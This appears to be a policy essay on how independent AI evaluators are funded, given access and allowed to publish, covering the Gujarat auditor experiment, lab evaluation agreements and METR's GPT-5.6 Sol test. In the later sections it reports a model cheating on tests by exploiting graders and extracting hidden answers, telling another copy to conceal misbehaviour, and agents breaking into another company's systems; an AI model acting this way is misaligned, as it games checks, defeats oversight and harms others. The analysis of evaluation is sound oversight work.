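The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

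The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, while the other plants kept the old system. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked the auditors by repeating their measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, implausibly many readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported accurately for plants under the new system but still reported falsely for the others. The problem therefore lay mostly in the auditors' incentives.

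The treated plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much emissions normally vary between plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties once the regulator received accurate reports.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result is good reason to doubt any scheme in which labs choose and pay their own auditors, including the one Illinois will begin in 2028. It shows that professional auditors can do seriously unreliable work for years in a system that seems respectable. It doesn't show that AI evaluators are doing the same. Gujarat's auditors were falsifying measurements, while the bias METR describes affects decisions about which redactions to contest and which doubtful claims to leave out.

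It is also unclear which part of the reform produced the results, since the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together. METR already takes no fee from labs, so if central payment was the crucial change, its position is fairly good. If random assignment or back-checks mattered more, refusing fees solves the smaller part of the problem.

Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be difficult to copy in AI. The state had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. There are only a few frontier labs and a few dozen evaluators, most of them specialists, so a random draw could send a biosecurity group to investigate a hacking incident. An administrator could still choose at random among the three or four groups qualified for a particular task.

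Back-checks look easier to transfer, but only for some of the work. A second team can remeasure the dust from a smoke stack, and it can also rerun a sample of an evaluator's hacking tests on the same version of a model and compare the results. But it can't rerun a judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely. The nearest equivalent would be to give another team the same evidence without telling it what the first team concluded, and then publish any disagreement. The lab would have to give the second team access too.

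The plants' response is the part least likely to apply to AI labs. The plants cut pollution because a regulator that could punish them was reading the reports. A more accurate report on an AI lab might change nothing if nobody has the power or the will to act on it.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed alternative. Labs would have to pay into a pooled fund, and a separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator would first reject bidders without the necessary skills and security, then compare prices, and rotate the work where several evaluators qualified. A lab could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a more lenient one. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing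 agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The proposal also includes a protected reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither the labs nor the original evaluator could block. These repeat tests are similar to Gujarat's back-checks.

Precedents support parts of this plan. Since 2002, US law has made public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors, so a government can make an industry pay for its own oversight. But the companies still choose and pay their auditors, so this isn't evidence that central assignment works. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent for central assignment, because it can order an independent review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer while the firm pays.

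Voluntary funding pools protect an evaluator's independence less well than compulsory ones. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust, with an initial commitment of $130 million over six years. Meta can't take this money back, but the board relies on Meta to add more. If AI labs set up a similar trust, evaluators would have secure funding until the money ran low, and would then depend on the labs' goodwill again.

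Governments could pay evaluators directly, or collect fees from labs and have officials do the reviewing, as the US Food and Drug Administration has done with drug companies since 1992. This would shift control of the funding from the labs to politicians, who have interests of their own. An administration keen to speed up AI development might not renew the contract of an evaluator that kept finding reasons for delay. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, deals with a similar problem by taking money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review its research, independently of the sponsors and of each other. An evaluator with several funders whose interests differ can more easily risk upsetting one of them.

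Cooling-off periods reduce conflicts of interest when people move between labs and evaluators. A rule might bar people from evaluating a lab for a year after leaving it, as California's will in some cases, or from joining a lab soon after evaluating it. This is a serious drawback in such a small field, because the people who best understand how a lab trains its models have often worked at one. Cooling-off periods also don't address friendships, marriages or shared offices, so evaluators need to disclose those ties and keep the people who have them off the affected assessments.

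Compulsory liability insurance, which AI Frontiers favours, makes the assessor pay for being too lenient. The idea has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie describe this as the beginning of the country's TÜV inspection bodies.

The incentive is weaker for the largest risks, though. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in capital covers a lab that has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer can't lose more than its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. It would therefore have much less reason than the public to demand better safeguards. Governments could limit this problem by requiring more capital or spreading the risk over many insurers.

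| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pooled fund with a separate administrator | Money and selection | Needs legislation; leaves access with the lab |
| Government payment | Money | Evaluator may fear upsetting the government |
| Random assignment | Selection | Few evaluators are qualified for each task |
| Cooling-off periods | Past and future jobs | Excludes scarce experts; ignores friendships |
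| Compulsory liability insurance | Makes leniency costly to the assessor | Insurer's losses stop at its capital |

Combining a pooled fund with assignment by an administrator would do the most to reduce labs' influence over how evaluators are funded and selected, but it would require legislation. In the meantime, labs could do some of this voluntarily by paying into a common fund and letting someone else pick the evaluator. That would be a better sign of good faith than a larger budget for an evaluator the lab picked itself.

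### Who controls the infrastructure?

None of these remedies gives an evaluator control over the models and computers it needs. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues published a framework for examining this problem, called PAAI after its four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power is who controls the evaluation. Access is the terms on which evaluators can use models, computing and data, and adequacy is whether that access is good enough for the purpose. Independence here means that evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue working without a provider's approval.

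The framework's most useful distinction is between design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An evaluator with complete design authority may still be unable to run its test next year if others withdraw these resources.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings between 2022 and 2025. Three researchers coded each project separately, then settled their disagreements. In three projects, African teams designed the evaluation but ran it on outside infrastructure, mostly through free credits from AI or cloud companies. One of these teams had to piece together five short-term sources. All three reached only partial independence, as did a fourth team that had some control over its infrastructure. The two that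 reached high independence, Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African project SAfriSenti, controlled both the design and the infrastructure.

Neither Sunbird nor SAfriSenti needed much money for computing. Sunbird used about 20 hours of processor time for one study, and a foundation grant paid for it. SAfriSenti used university hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, while a company can usually withdraw credits.

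The finding is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But in the cases studied, good design alone never made up for a lack of independence. Twelve projects are too few for statistics, and the sample doesn't cover every African evaluation.

To test whether poverty alone explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada, a rich country, has no larger documented role in running the models than Kenya does, though the public record doesn't show whether either country wanted one. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring tools.

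The framework wasn't designed for METR, but it helps explain METR's position. Under the framework's rules, METR's donations would count as its own resources, and its free tokens would count as only partly under its control. METR has even less control over its access to unreleased models, because the lab can end it. METR can design any test it likes and still be, at best, partly independent in this sense. Raising more donations or dropping every donor linked to Anthropic wouldn't change that.

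Adan and colleagues recommend that labs give evaluators renewable access for several years, including access to model internals when a test requires it. An evaluator with two guaranteed years of access could publish a damaging report in the first year and check in the second whether the lab had fixed the problem, but only if the lab could not withdraw access because it disliked the findings.

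## Who controls what evaluators may see and publish?

To check a safety claim, an evaluator often needs to see information that an AI lab would never show a competitor. For example, if a lab says that its training never rewarded a model for deceiving people, the evaluator has to look at the training data and the rules the lab used to score the model's answers. The lab wants to know what the evaluator may publish before it decides how much to show, so the two sides negotiate access and publication together.

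When METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let METR read the model's raw written reasoning and gave it other sensitive information. METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top of its post on the results that, because of this access, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had deep access to internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

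### What counts as access

Access has three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

Evaluators describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds things customers don't get, such as a version without safety filters or the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). With white-box access, an evaluator can examine the calculations inside the model.

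The information evaluators may see ranges from the lab's published documents to its training records, internal test results and conversations with staff. This information can change how they interpret a test result. For example, if a lab trained its model on problems very similar to those in a hacking test, a high score shows less about how the model would handle an unfamiliar network.

An evaluator also needs enough time to use the model and the information. METR and Redwood had too little time when they investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The researchers first had two days at OpenAI and eventually got six, over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the researchers had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents,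 whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

White-box access with full information probably allows the most accurate assessments, but it exposes the most secrets. Such access makes the most sense when a model is far more capable than its predecessors, or when the lab will use the result to decide on a release. Software that lets an evaluator run tests on a model's internals without copying them could reduce the risk of leaks.

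Both companies used the phrase "employee-like access" in autumn 2026. The phrase is partly about who decides what the evaluator looks at next. An employee who notices something odd in a log can usually open the related files and ask a colleague about it. An outside evaluator normally has to request each new item, and the lab can refuse. In practice, employee-like access means an evaluator may look at anything the lab hasn't specifically excluded.

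### The October negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But in mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October.

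The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. These are ordinary worries for a technology company, and some of the labs' contracts already deal with them. A contract that Reuters saw can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. But "confidential" may cover the facts that determine how risky a model is.

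Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it normally did, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

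These replies leave much of the Reuters story undisputed. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial covered only the full text of reports. However, Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and anyone on the evaluators' side had a reason to make the talks public while the terms were still being negotiated.

By the time of the Reuters story, more than 200 researchers had signed the September open letter on evaluators' independence, which also asks for broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that they disclose any redactions and limits on access.

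### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms the next day, in a post that gives the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. It is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters describes:

- **Lowest tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Middle tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
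- **Highest tier:** evaluators get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

METR is in the highest tier. Its six staff at Anthropic can use internal systems to roughly the same extent as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks (the risks of a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend).

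The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its design). Anthropic excludes the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. METR also has to keep the team separate, so METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

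Most of these exclusions are easy to defend, but the ones for model design and legally privileged material could matter in an investigation. A safety argument that relies on a model's written reasoning is weaker if the model's design lets it do much of its reasoning without writing it down, and an evaluator who can't see the design may not know this. Legal privilege could hide an incident if the company's lawyers ran the internal review of it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has used privilege this way, and METR could report that the exclusion had blocked an important question.

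Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. These terms are close to what Amodei promised in September and much less restrictive than the strict control that Reuters' sources described ten days earlier.

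Anthropic said its arrangements with evaluators other than METR, including Accenture, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

Some caution is understandable with a new partner that will handle dangerous biological information, but an approval right also lets Anthropic block a report for reasons unrelated to security. Readers should give a favourable review from the lowest tier less weight than one from METR, since Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

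### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gives evaluators access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These resources include saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator gets the resources OpenAI has agreed to provide for a particular question, so the four agreements differ considerably.

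A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it wants to find out whether models try to subvert alignment or controls, either their own or their successors'. According to thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

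OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview. It can also withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, Mother Jones reports. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in private.

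Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or the logs showed a gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo had no other evidence, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report when there is no written record.

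Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a lab trains a model by rewarding desired behaviour. METR can sample saved versions of the model from different points in the run, along with records of the model's behaviour in training and testing and of what the monitoring system flagged. It can also set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a more extensive assessment. The two have also agreed in outline on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have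 not settled its scope.

**Transluce** will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests the company uses to check a model's alignment late in training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests, documents from the safety case and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce isn't taking payment, though OpenAI will provide equipment and pay for computing.

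Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under the agreement, Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. It can take disputes to OpenAI executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted findings.

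**Goodfire** will send researchers to analyse the internal workings of models during training and help OpenAI debug them. OpenAI calls its own researchers the primary audience for this work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares it to contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI improve its models. The work may make those models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a check on the company.

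| Agreement | Access | Duration | Scope | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | No end date announced | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Yes, without Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Limited | One review; wider access possible afterwards | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Covered by Anthropic's approval right | Only with approval |
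| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Four claims about subversion | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and METR | Saved versions and records from one training run | Not announced | Misaligned behaviour in that run; monitoring test still under discussion | No separate terms announced | No separate terms announced |
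| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's late-training alignment tests | Non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | No separate terms announced | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI |

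### Altman's pledge and the signed terms

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the November agreements don't provide it. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that staff can point out what an evaluator has missed, and that their messages to each other show what they are worried about. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also notes that OpenAI mentions its commitments under the White House accord in its post, but not Altman's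 pledge.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small. It told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. The company says it developed the rules with input from the assessors. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how long evaluators must wait before publishing certain findings.

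A narrow assessment also has advantages. Apollo's staff have four months to examine four specific claims, and may produce better evidence on them than a team working without a plan. A written scope lets readers see which questions the assessors didn't address. But a narrow assessment is unlikely to reveal a problem that neither side thought to include, and finding such problems was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside labs.

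The case for a pilot doesn't explain why OpenAI promised more in September. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and similar fears of leaks, yet it gave METR much broader access about five weeks after the two pledges. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year, but OpenAI had also worked with METR before. thezvi hopes the pilot will still lead to the access Altman promised.

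Some evidence supports this hope. OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. They haven't settled the details. If OpenAI let the evaluators choose whom to interview, that would be a better sign than more documents, because managers would have less influence over what evaluators hear.

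### The dismissed safety researchers

Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI have criticised the November terms. All three had worked closely on the METR report about the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't say whether the dismissals were justified.

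One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, before the agreements, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in their access to safety information. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

All three former employees see the agreements as a retreat from that promise. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

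They know OpenAI's dealings with evaluators first-hand, but they have just lost their jobs and may judge the company harshly. The published terms support their main point, though. OpenAI approves the staff whom Apollo may interview, decides on Transluce's requests for more access, and can refuse to attest to what employees say. An outsider would therefore have trouble finding out if OpenAI were hiding something, although the terms don't prove that it intends to.

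The dismissals could also make the evaluators' work harder. An employee who knows that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues over information they shared with outsiders may tell an assessor as little as possible, even in a company-approved interview. thezvi points out that this could happen whether or not the dismissals were justified. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing exactly what they may discuss with assessors and promising not to punish them for it.

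### Reading a redacted report

A redacted report can still be informative if the evaluator is allowed to describe what is missing. In its report on the risk of rogue deployments at four labs, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it noted. Readers can't check this, but they know that METR saw the missing material and didn't think it changed the result. They also know which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

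An evaluator can also check what a lab redacts from its own report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its own conclusions. In an earlier review, METR found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and that the company had marked them accurately. Readers who saw only the public version couldn't have judged for themselves whether the redactions were harmless.

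A report may also leave out important evidence without any visible redaction. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and had no specific redactions to comment on, but the section relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic had not included in the document.

Redacted reports are much harder to interpret if the evaluator can't mention the redactions. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 40, and the labs, citing confidentiality, remove the problem from 15 of those reports. The public then sees 25 reports with a serious problem and 75 without. If the evaluators can't mention the redactions, the 75 look alike, although one in five conceals a serious problem. If the evaluators can say that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers can identify those 15. They still won't know what the problems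 were, but they will know not to treat those reports as reassuring.

In both cases, readers can rely on a serious problem that does appear, because the lab either chose not to remove it or had no right to. For example, the summary that METR and Redwood published about OpenAI's monitoring describes several vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that the system had flaws. But readers can't conclude that those were the only important ones. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations, and in November Apollo and Transluce obtained terms that allow them to say when redactions affected their conclusions.

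Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, whether good or bad, so readers can't infer anything about those models' safety from its silence. This is a serious gap, because a lab may use its most capable models internally for some time before releasing them. If OpenAI instead decided case by case what Transluce could publish, silence might at least raise suspicion, but OpenAI would also have more opportunity to suppress only the bad results.

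A single refused attestation is also ambiguous. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm something, the employee may have been wrong, OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep the information secret, or it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. Ten refusals on the same topic would suggest that somebody should investigate, and the Safety and Security Committee would be an obvious choice.

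Even a complete account of redactions doesn't show every way a lab can influence a report, because it doesn't cover what the evaluator decided not to write. METR and Redwood told readers that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But according to Reuters, they also acknowledged that they hadn't wanted to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

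## What happens when the audiences want different things?

METR and Redwood wrote their Hugging Face report partly with future invitations from labs in mind, which may have made readers who wanted a blunter account trust them somewhat less. An evaluator that needs acceptance from labs, regulators, investors and users will face many choices like this, because doing what one audience asks can prevent it from doing what another wants.

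### Why pleasing one audience can put off another

The legal scholar Julia Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), studies regulation shared by several public and private organisations, with none in charge. Many of the private ones have no legal power. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, sets forestry standards but can't force timber companies to follow them, so it has to win over the companies as well as the campaigners and shoppers who put pressure on them.

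Audiences can make conflicting demands that no regulator could fully meet. Black points out that companies may accept a regulator only if industry representatives or technical experts run its main board, while campaign groups and governments want broader membership. The regulator can't give both sides most of the seats. Black calls this a "legitimacy dilemma", where one audience will accept an organisation only if it does the opposite of what another audience requires. An evaluator faces a version of this dilemma when it hires former lab staff for their expertise and critics object to its social ties.

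Support from one audience can also come with conditions that affect the others. The Financial Action Taskforce, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Both objected to its blacklists of countries that didn't comply, so the Taskforce had to drop the blacklists.

Trying to satisfy every audience can be worse than choosing among them. ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership, structure and procedures, partly in response to conflicting demands. Black cites the political scientist Jonathan Koppell's view that it ended up with little legitimacy with anyone, a condition he named "multiple accountability disorder". Some charities that adopted the financial audits and reporting governments wanted became more bureaucratic and more distant from the communities they served.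 An evaluator whose researchers spend their time filling in standard forms for regulators might likewise get worse at noticing strange behaviour in a new model.

Black's argument is theoretical, and she draws her cases from other people's research. She notes that there had been very little sustained study of how private regulators respond to conflicting demands. The regulators she discusses write rules for others to follow, which most AI evaluators don't do. But evaluators have the same basic weakness, since they have no legal power over the labs and depend on others choosing to listen.

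### Five ways to respond

In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver identified five ways an organisation can respond to outside pressure, which Black summarises. Each has a version for evaluators:

- An evaluator can comply, as METR did when it let OpenAI review and approve its June 2026 post in return for sensitive information.
- It can compromise. Transluce agreed not to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, but kept the right to report which of its requests OpenAI refused.
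- It can avoid the demand. Many readers of METR's report on rogue deployments would probably have liked a ranking of the four labs, but METR tried not to invite comparisons.
- It can defy the demand, for instance by turning down a contract that lets the lab approve its report and saying publicly why.
- It can manipulate the demand by trying to change what the audience wants. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter did this by proposing what should count as independence. Manipulation in this sense needn't be dishonest.

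Black argues that organisations sometimes ignore an audience they could easily please, contrary to Oliver's prediction that they would always comply when they stood to gain a lot of legitimacy. The Church of England, for example, had largely resisted financial and managerial controls that would have raised its standing with some people. Black suggests that a regulator is more likely to refuse a demand if it depends little on the audience and the audience can't force it to act. Refusal is also more likely if the demand conflicts with the regulator's aims, would limit its freedom, has little support elsewhere, or would have uncertain results.

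Black doesn't test these hypotheses, but they suggest that evaluators will concede more to labs than to users, because a lab can end an evaluator's access while users have almost no power over evaluators. The concessions METR has admitted fit this prediction, though METR is only one evaluator and is unusually open about them. Laws could change the balance. An Illinois auditor with a legal right to see a lab's records will have less reason to worry about annoying the lab, and an evaluator that needs a state licence will have more reason to please the state.

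### One result and four audiences

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to serve several audiences with one result. METR tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but it may finish them in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

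GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts:

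| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may make the model look less capable than it is. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the cheating attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this capable. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

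METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures because the independent measurement had failed.

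A regulator with a fixed threshold would struggle to use the three estimates. Suppose a law imposed stricter duties on any model with a horizon above 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it if cheating counted as success. If the regulator excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it couldn't tell whether the model was above the threshold. It could write METR's standard method into the law, but then a model that cheated more would get a lower score, and its developer might escape the stricter duties.

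The regulator could instead make the lab show that the whole range of plausible values was below the threshold. An unreliable test would then trigger the stricter duties, which would close the loophole but give labs a reason to make cheating harder to detect. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection.

The regulator can sometimes act on an uncertain estimate. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it put the time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 162 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but the whole range is far below 100 hours, so the regulator would know what to do.

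An investor who wants one figure would probably choose 11.3 hours, because it comes from METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts that roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An investor who chose 270 hours would think OpenAI's product was in a quite different class. Neither figure is a sound basis for valuing the company. The investor would do better to ask how often the model cheats in customers' work, since OpenAI could lose business if its coding tool passes tests by exploiting bugs.

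Researchers could do the most with the result. METR found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software set-up. It thought the prompts and task wording could affect the rate, which researchers could test by changing them. METR even found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected misbehaviour during internal use and told METR about it. This suggested to METR that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But the incidents included the model telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether models are just getting better at evading a lab's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

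For a user, the number of hours matters much less than the cheating. Someone who asks the model to fix a program should check that it has fixed the fault and hasn't just found a way to pass the tests. The Decoder's article for general readers, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, led with the cheating and reported that the estimates were barely usable. It also called the cheating rate the highest "among all publicly tested models", but METR's claim covered only models it had tested itself in one set-up. The rate in ordinary use may also differ from the rate in METR's tests.

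METR published all three estimates with a warning, which gave researchers what they needed. Investors and perhaps regulators would have preferred a single number, but publishing only one would have given researchers good reason to trust METR less.

### Which harms should evaluators test for?

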